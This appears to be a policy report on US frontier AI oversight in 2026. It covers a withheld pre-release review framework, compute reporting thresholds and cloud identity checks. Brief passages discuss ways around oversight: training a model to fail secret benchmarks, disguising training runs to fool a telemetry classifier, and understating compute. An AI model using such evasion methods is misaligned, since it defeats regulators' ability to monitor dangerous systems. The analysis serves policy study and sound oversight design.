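The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government's index of the records confirms that the framework exists as a seven-page document dated 31 July.

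The government withheld the framework by citing three exemptions in the Act, which cover classified national security information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged documents that pass within or between agencies. The first is surprising because the White House official had suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. Some passages may be classified, perhaps those describing the benchmark, but the Act requires agencies to release any parts they can reasonably separate from exempt material. The government said the framework had no such parts. It may also have trouble defending the exemption for internal documents, since it had gone through the framework with outside companies. In early November, three months after completing the framework, the government was still withholding all of it.

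### CAISSI's independence and capacity

CAISSI might have offset some of this secrecy by publishing its own results. It published assessments of Chinese models in July 2026, but by August members of Congress were asking why its public reports had stopped. It had not resumed them by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

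The same report describes some disorder at the centre. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. This claim is less certain than the vacancy or the halt in publication, because the sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

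Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. Regular public reports would make interference easier to detect, so the halt in publication makes the new reporting line more worrying.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its workload would depend on how often developers submit models. If each of the six companies that signed a White House safety accord in September submitted a model every two months, and each review took a month, CAISSI would have three models under review on average. It would have six if the companies submitted one every month.

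Making the reviews mandatory would not solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require the centre to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The institute argued that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

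### Arguments about secrecy

The administration has not publicly explained why it is keeping the framework secret, but there are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them and so avoid designation. It could also stop improving the model's cyber skills just below a published threshold. Attackers who saw the tasks might learn which kinds of attack the government considered feasible for AI.

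These reasons apply much less to rules about how long a review lasts or how the government chooses partners. A few details, such as how agencies store the models, might help someone steal them, but the government could redact those details.

Another possible reason is speed. Federal agencies usually consult the public before they adopt binding rules, which can take years. The agencies wrote this framework in 60 days, which matters when models improve so quickly. Speed could explain why officials did not consult the public while writing the framework, but not why they continued to withhold the finished seven-page document.

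Companies also need to know that the government will protect their unreleased products, and a promise of confidentiality probably makes them more willing to cooperate. But the government could keep each company's models and test results confidential and still publish the general rules for reviews.

Secrecy creates problems for developers as well as the public. Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency for tests they cannot see. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers cannot tell whether the review tests for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

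The large companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it, while competitors have to guess what it contains. Trusted partners gain a further advantage if they can use a powerful model before their rivals. The effect on open-weight developers is harder to judge. They are exempt from the review and any delay it causes, but officials generally left them out of the early discussions, and they have no obvious way to become trusted partners.

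Protect Democracy goes further and says that the executive branch is deciding which models companies may release, and to whom. The strongest evidence is from June, when the government made Anthropic suspend two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict another. Both events predate the framework, so they do not show that officials have used it to control a release.

### Arguments about voluntary review

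The main advantage of a voluntary system is that the president could start it without waiting for Congress. It can also adapt quickly, and companies may share information that a law would not require. By late July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all let the government examine models before a general release.

That record is weaker evidence for voluntary review than it seems, because the companies knew what had happened to Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. If she is right, the system may cover the leading American developers fairly well, but it relies on the threat of other government powers, whose use companies cannot easily predict.

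The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the review could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The definition is a real concern because it reportedly excludes open-weight models. Thirty days is plenty for running existing tests, even long ones such as Zero Energy, but may not be enough to find abilities that the standard tests miss.

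According to the same analysis, the review itself carries a risk. If federal systems hold sensitive details about many frontier models and the flaws they have found, those systems become attractive targets for spies and criminals. The Congressional Research Service does not recommend for or against mandatory testing but suggests that Congress consider whether the risks now justify it.

AI companies also disagree about government review before release. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory tests and would let the government block high-risk models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open models improve competition and cyber defence. These positions partly match the companies' commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run open ones.

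### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, published two proposals for improving the system without making it mandatory. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process can notice.

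This objection is stronger because the NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at doing so. Kosiba, an NSA official, told Defense One (2026) that the agency was having many conversations with frontier developers, and the article described an increasingly aggressive effort to obtain and use new AI systems. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to involve it in the tests, but an agency that wants to use a model may judge the risks of releasing it differently from one that only defends networks. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it reviews, though any such limits are in the unpublished terms.

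Under the federation's first proposal, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government funds but does not run directly. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do not depend on money from AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to federal approval of cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and an agency then authorises it.

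The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. It says less about whether the assessors would be independent of the government. The centres it names work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and may be reluctant to criticise an important client. They would probably catch technical mistakes in the benchmark, but they would be a weaker check on a politically motivated decision.

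Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then see whether it qualified and, if not, what it needed to change. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark and would make favouritism easier to spot, so this proposal is the easier of the two to justify.

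Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a similar compromise for the threshold. The government would keep its detailed tests classified but publish a rough measure, based on computing power or capability, that told developers when to expect a review. Export controls on chips already work this way, with public limits on technical performance. A public measure would make it somewhat easier for developers to deliberately avoid review, so the government would need to update it often and keep the right to examine models that fell just below it.

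### Britain's voluntary system

Britain also relies on developers' consent. At the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, and no British law requires them to submit models to AISI. But a civilian body leads the testing, because AISI is part of the technology ministry. AISI also publishes many of its findings, including those on the accident in its own cyber tests in July 2026. Developers have continued to work with it, which suggests that a government can publish much about its tests without losing voluntary access to models.

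Britain is in a weak position because most of the companies it depends on are American. Executive Order 14409 offers the US government exclusive access to covered models before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a broader shift in which governments treat access to frontier models as a matter of national security. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond when reporters asked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

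AISI was still testing leading American models in the autumn. But it announced its results for GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI had released the model, so the announcement is weak evidence that Britain still gets access before the public does.

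## Reporting large training runs

The government can review a model before release only if it knows the model is coming. Under Executive Order 14409, it relies on developers to volunteer that information. A legal duty to report needs a trigger that developers can check before training begins, when there is no model to test. Most governments that have written such a duty have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duty applies.

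### Why governments chose training compute

Computing hardware is easier to find and count than the other ingredients of a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data and algorithms, whereas a supplier can refuse to sell chips. Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making chips.

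Compute also roughly indicates what a model will be able to do. As developers use more of it, their models get steadily better at predicting the next fragment of text, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that this makes compute the best first filter available. Developers can easily estimate it before training, and a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold also spares small companies. The paper recommends using the threshold to determine which models officials examine, and capability tests to determine which safeguards a developer must add.

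Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that training compute predicts a model's average score across many tasks but does not reliably predict its score on any one of them. This limits its usefulness for national security, because an agency mostly wants to know about a few skills, such as writing exploits. A compute threshold can help the agency decide which models to test for those skills, but it cannot replace the tests.

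### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate is C = 6ND. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each weight requires for each token:

- To make a prediction, the model multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations.
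- To pass the error back to earlier parts of the model, the training program does another multiplication and addition.
- To work out how the weight itself should change, the program does one more multiplication and addition.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^26. Using just over 4 per cent more data would take the run above it.

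The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. The same correction would raise the 400-billion-parameter example to about 1.02 × 10^26, so the developer's duty to report would depend on the counting method. A law with a compute threshold ought to specify which method to use.

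The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only a small part of the network. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion weights at a time needs about as much compute per token as a model that uses all of its 50 billion weights. A threshold based on total size would treat the two very differently.

A second, hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. On the assumptions used earlier for Alstott's threshold (10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent of peak speed), 10,000 chips need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 need about 29 days. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the normal range, so 10,000 chips could take between 193 and 579 days.

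The largest training runs usually last two to four months. To reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, a developer needs roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of these chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Clusters that large were rare in 2023, but the AI company xAI had one with 100,000 of these chips by July 2024.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set provisional thresholds, which the department could later replace:

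- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Developers above the model threshold had to report any training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they were guarding the weights, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems. Until NIST published guidance on testing, these results included any tests they had run of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. None of these duties required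 a company to get permission before training.

The threshold for clusters was high. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster needed 100,000 chips to reach it, ten times the number Alstott had suggested a month earlier. A developer with 50,000 chips could have trained a model to 10^26 operations in about 58 days without owning a reportable cluster. It would still have had to report the model, so the cluster reports were mainly useful as a check on the largest sites. They would not have given the government a full list of places where someone could train a frontier model.

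The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depended on the numerical format they used. AI chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips might have reached the threshold using 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify a format.

### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out in full. The system had four steps:

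1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do so within six months.
2. BIS would send questions on the subjects listed in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions.
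4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

BIS also tightened some definitions. It excluded the higher speeds that chip makers quote for "sparsity", in which a chip skips numbers set to zero, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the 6ND estimate does. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

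The proposal left unclear whether developers should add together the compute from successive training runs on the same model. Executive Order 14110 had counted all the compute used to train a model, but BIS applied its threshold to "any AI model training run". Its definition of training included later fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with further examples. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations in one run and 3 × 10^25 in a later one might have concluded that it had nothing to report.

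BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing thresholds.

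How the government would have used the reports is less clear. BIS promised to keep them confidential and said they would help it decide whether the defence industry needed more investment or better safeguards. But the proposal contained no procedure for responding if a report described a dangerous model.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). BIS never finalised the rule. The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could probably issue a similar instruction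 without new legislation.

A second federal threshold was also dropped. In January 2025, BIS issued an export rule that restricted some models trained with 10^26 or more operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists that rule as defunct.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that Executive Order 14110 showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. The evidence for this is fairly weak. BIS surveyed a few large companies once, but their answers were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful they were.

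### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a tenth of the American one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on further duties to test and secure the model, but it can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact justify it.

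A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of knowing that a model will cross it. The second condition is hard to apply because developers become certain only gradually. In the typical sequence Erben and colleagues describe, a developer plans its data centres three to twelve months before training, when it has only a vague idea of the final compute. It designs the model one to three months before training and runs small experiments two to six weeks before. It commits the chips in the last two weeks or so, when it can estimate the total compute with high confidence. Erben and colleagues would put the first notification at this stage, with further reports once training ends and once the model is final. Regulators would then have little time to prepare before training started, but usually several months before it finished.

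California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was sceptical of compute thresholds in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether the law should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks". A year later, he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

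| Law or rule | Threshold for training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS proposed rule (US) | 10^26 operations in a training run | Never finalised |
| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 FLOP in total | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
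| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed these thresholds, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, starts with companies that own enough hardware to train such models. It then looks for other developers whose models score at least as well as the weakest model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

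Forecasts of how many models will be trained with more than 10^25 FLOP vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a narrower range of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Even 100 models would be a lot for a regulator to examine closely.

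Less information is available about models above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, BIS thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below that threshold. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. If that rate has continued since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a comparable run at the end of 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP. The leading developers' current models have therefore very probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold designed for what was then the next generation.

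### More efficient algorithms

The published case for compute thresholds comes largely from a small group of researchers. Lennart Heim co-wrote both studies called *Training Compute Thresholds*, the paper by Sastry and colleagues, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams. The critics are also connected. Sara Hooker ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote a prominent critique in 2024, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* cites it.

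Hooker's main objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, since small models now often outperform larger ones. Developers keep finding better data and training methods. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A model trained with that smaller amount would be just as dangerous, but the American thresholds would no longer cover it.

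How serious this is depends on the purpose of the threshold. If a government wants early warning of abilities no model has had before, it can watch the largest training runs, because leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than spend less on compute. If it wants to cover every model that can do a certain kind of damage, it has to keep lowering the threshold, which brings in more small developers and many old models.

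Erben and colleagues favour early warning. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the European figure to 10^26. This would keep officials' workload manageable, but they would need another way to deal with the cheaper models that follow, including open-weight ones.

Governments also lack good evidence about how quickly a threshold should change. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that efficiency gains might gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and that measuring efficiency gains at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive.

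One option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then rise automatically as the largest runs grow, but companies would find it harder to plan, and a leading developer could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that reviews the threshold continuously and publishes its expectations in advance.

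### Compute spent after initial training

Developers do much of their work on a model after the first long training run, and this can add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the language models they knew of. They recommend leaving it out of the count, partly for this reason and partly because developers may fine-tune the same model many times.

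This advice soon looked dated. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it used about 20 per cent of the compute on training after the initial run. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes the weights of the finished model, except very small amounts. The European and Californian laws also count later training.

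A broader definition captures large amounts of later training but misses small amounts that have large effects. Erben and colleagues calculate that one late stage in training Tülu 405B, an adapted version of Llama 3.1, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. The average score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that similar methods can greatly improve specific abilities. Any sensible compute threshold would miss so little additional training, so a regulator needs to retest important models after updates.

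Compute used at run time is a bigger gap. A model may give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the user uses enough compute at run time. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but AISI's cyber tests showed the same kind of effect, so it matters for at least one dangerous skill.

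Erben and colleagues reply that users and other companies do much of this computing after release, so it falls outside a rule for developers. That explains why the law leaves it out, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A stronger reply is that extra run-time compute also helps the largest models, so a training threshold should still cover most of the leading ones. It is much less likely to cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous when someone spends heavily on running it.

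### Models trained on another model's outputs

A developer can save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the European threshold, even if training the model that produced the data took more than 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator could count the compute used to produce synthetic training data, but the total would be hard to calculate. A developer might generate 100 answers and keep only the best one, or use outputs from several companies that do not disclose their compute. UltraFeedback, a public training dataset, was built using 17 models. Other developers can also reuse the data, so it is unclear which model's total should include the compute. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving this compute out of the count,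 although they acknowledge that the introductory text of the AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities to include.

New York's legislature tried a more direct solution in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This avoids calculating how much of the large model's compute to count toward the small one. It works less well if the developer used a competitor's model without permission and has a reason to hide the distillation.

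### Checking the reports

The thresholds rely on developers to report their own compute honestly. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the figures or find unreported training runs. Developers can also spread training over many sites, which makes a large run harder for outsiders to recognise.

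Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require both the 6ND estimate and the hardware estimate, then compare them. Electricity use could provide a third estimate. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protect employees who report violations. Some of these checks would need little new legal power in Europe, where the AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary documents.

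These comparisons would catch large errors better than small ones. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as clearly implausible. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore report 9 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26 and within the normal range of disagreement. A developer that controlled all the records could also falsify both estimates so that they matched.

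Outright fraud would still be risky, because large developers track their compute closely for financial reasons and many employees would know the real figure. Companies are more likely to choose whichever counting method gives the lowest result, which clear counting rules would help prevent. Detecting fraud would take evidence that the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's records or measurements made by the chips themselves.

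### Thresholds for capability, cost or company size

A capability threshold, such as the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409, is closer than a compute threshold to what governments care about. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and test scores depend on the testers' effort and the developer's honesty. A compute threshold is less precise but can be applied earlier, so the two are more useful together than either is alone.

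Governments could also base the reporting threshold on the cost of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, and that a given amount of compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper every year, so the same money would buy about two and a half times as much after three years. Regulators would have to adjust a cost threshold for this. Cost is also harder to define than compute, because they would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

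Rules could also depend on the developer's size. California combines size with compute, and reserves its heavier duties for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts, and more efficient algorithms do not make the measure obsolete. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new company with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties.

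Transformer defends compute thresholds as the best way to limit the burden of regulation, because they exempt nearly everyone. This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must report, but a weaker one for using it to decide which models are safe, since a model just below the threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it.

The federal government now has a capability threshold but no general requirement that developers report training. BIS's proposed rule would have given officials up to six months' notice of large training runs, including runs for models a company never intended to release.

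## Identity checks by cloud providers

A developer that reports its own training compute may get the figure wrong or lie about it. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a separate record of their use because it charges by the hour for each chip. The provider also knows who is paying and can cut off the service.

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for the next four years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that rentals are easier to control than sales because a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and stop supplying it at any time. After a sale, an exporter cannot take back the chip or control how the buyer uses it, and a buyer can build a large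 cluster from many small purchases.

A few companies also own most of the capacity. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by US technology companies. Only a minority of the sites held AI chips, and the exact number was unknown. These figures predate most of the recent construction. Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies now dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. Rules that cover only American providers would probably miss much of that trade.

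### The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed

Egan and Heim borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking, where the law makes banks identify their customers, look harder at risky ones and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Their version for compute has five parts:

1. **Threshold.** The government sets an amount of compute above which the checks apply, starting at roughly what GPT-4 took to train. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and gets a warning at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
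2. **Identity.** Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider establishes where the company is registered, who its directors are, and who controls it or owns at least 25 per cent of it. It checks the answers against government registries and asks in general terms what the computing is for.
3. **Records.** The provider keeps a record of each decision to supply or refuse compute above the threshold.
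4. **Reports.** The provider tells the government about customers who fit a high-risk profile. A customer might fit because it appears on a sanctions list, cannot explain its funding, or asks for far more compute than leading models need.
5. **Refusal.** The provider cuts off a customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks. The government can also order it to pause or end service to anyone who breaks the rules.

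A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and fine providers that deliberately ignored it.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A customer using 50,000 chips would trigger the 50 per cent warning after about 29 days. The provider would usually know about such a customer much earlier, because customers rarely get that many chips without negotiating with its sales staff.

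However, chip-hours overstate the compute that goes into any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as in the final training run, because it also runs experiments. A customer that had rented 10^26 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This error is tolerable if crossing the threshold only triggers an identity check, but it would be more serious if the customer lost access.

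Banking history suggests such a scheme would need enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice Congress later made a crime. The checks are also expensive. By one estimate, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Compute providers should spend much less, because very few of their customers would come near the threshold.

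### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A provider can tell from chip-hours how much computing a customer did, but not what it was for. Training a model and serving a finished one to millions of users can both use thousands of chips. Providers also promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data.

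The provider still knows which chips the customer ordered, how they are connected and how long they run. It can also measure network traffic and power. Egan and Heim thought traffic patterns might help distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), but they left this to later research.

Training should differ physically from inference because it does more work on each token. In the 6ND estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, while inference takes only the first two. Training therefore needs about three times as much computation, and roughly three times as much energy, to process the same text. A provider can't identify training from total electricity use alone, since it doesn't know how much text the customer is processing, but the extra work also affects how power and memory use change over time.

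Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well such signals work in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer rate. None of the readings reveals the customer's code, data or model weights, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else. They then built a classifier from 400 decision trees, each voting on whether a short stretch of readings, typically 30 seconds, comes from training.

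The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. To test it on new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained it without one family of disguises and then tested it on that family. It averaged 95.2 per cent against evaders who did not know how it worked. Against evaders who had studied an earlier version of it, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest cases.

Even the classifier with the best result would raise many false alarms if training were rare. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were training, the classifier would flag nearly all 20, along with about 30 others. A provider could accept that if a flag only led to a question for the customer. It could also require a higher probability before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training.

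The largest test used eight chips in one machine, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange data in distinctive ways. Their results give this some support, since the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that used several chips. But it has not been tested on a frontier cluster and may not be as accurate there.

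The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud provider can usually trust its readings because the customer does not control the hardware. A company that owns its chips could send a regulator false readings unless the hardware prevented it. Even a perfect classifier would detect training but not its purpose, so the identity check would still have to supply most of the evidence about intent.

### The 2024 identity rule and the bills on remote access

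The US government planned identity checks for cloud customers before it was much concerned about AI. In January 2021, Trump's Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to make providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing and storage) verify who was opening accounts, to combat malicious cyber activity. The department asked for comments that September but did not then issue a rule, according to Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

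The Commerce Department proposed a rule based on both orders on 29 January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes significant duties to identify, monitor and report on customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would also have let the commerce secretary exempt some providers and prohibit or set conditions on service to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

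The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it required identity checks on foreign customers whether or not they were training AI. It was also narrower, because it did not cover American customers, who train many of the most capable models. The government would have learned when a foreign company rented chips from an American provider, but not when a domestic developer did.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises the March 2025 version of the rule, which was still a proposal. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training.

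Members of Congress tried to restrict remote access more directly. A House bill of July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because American providers could lose business while China developed its own chips or rented elsewhere. The House later passed the Remote Access Security Act, which had the same aim as the 2023 bill, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

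The gap came from how BIS defined an export. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A provider in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

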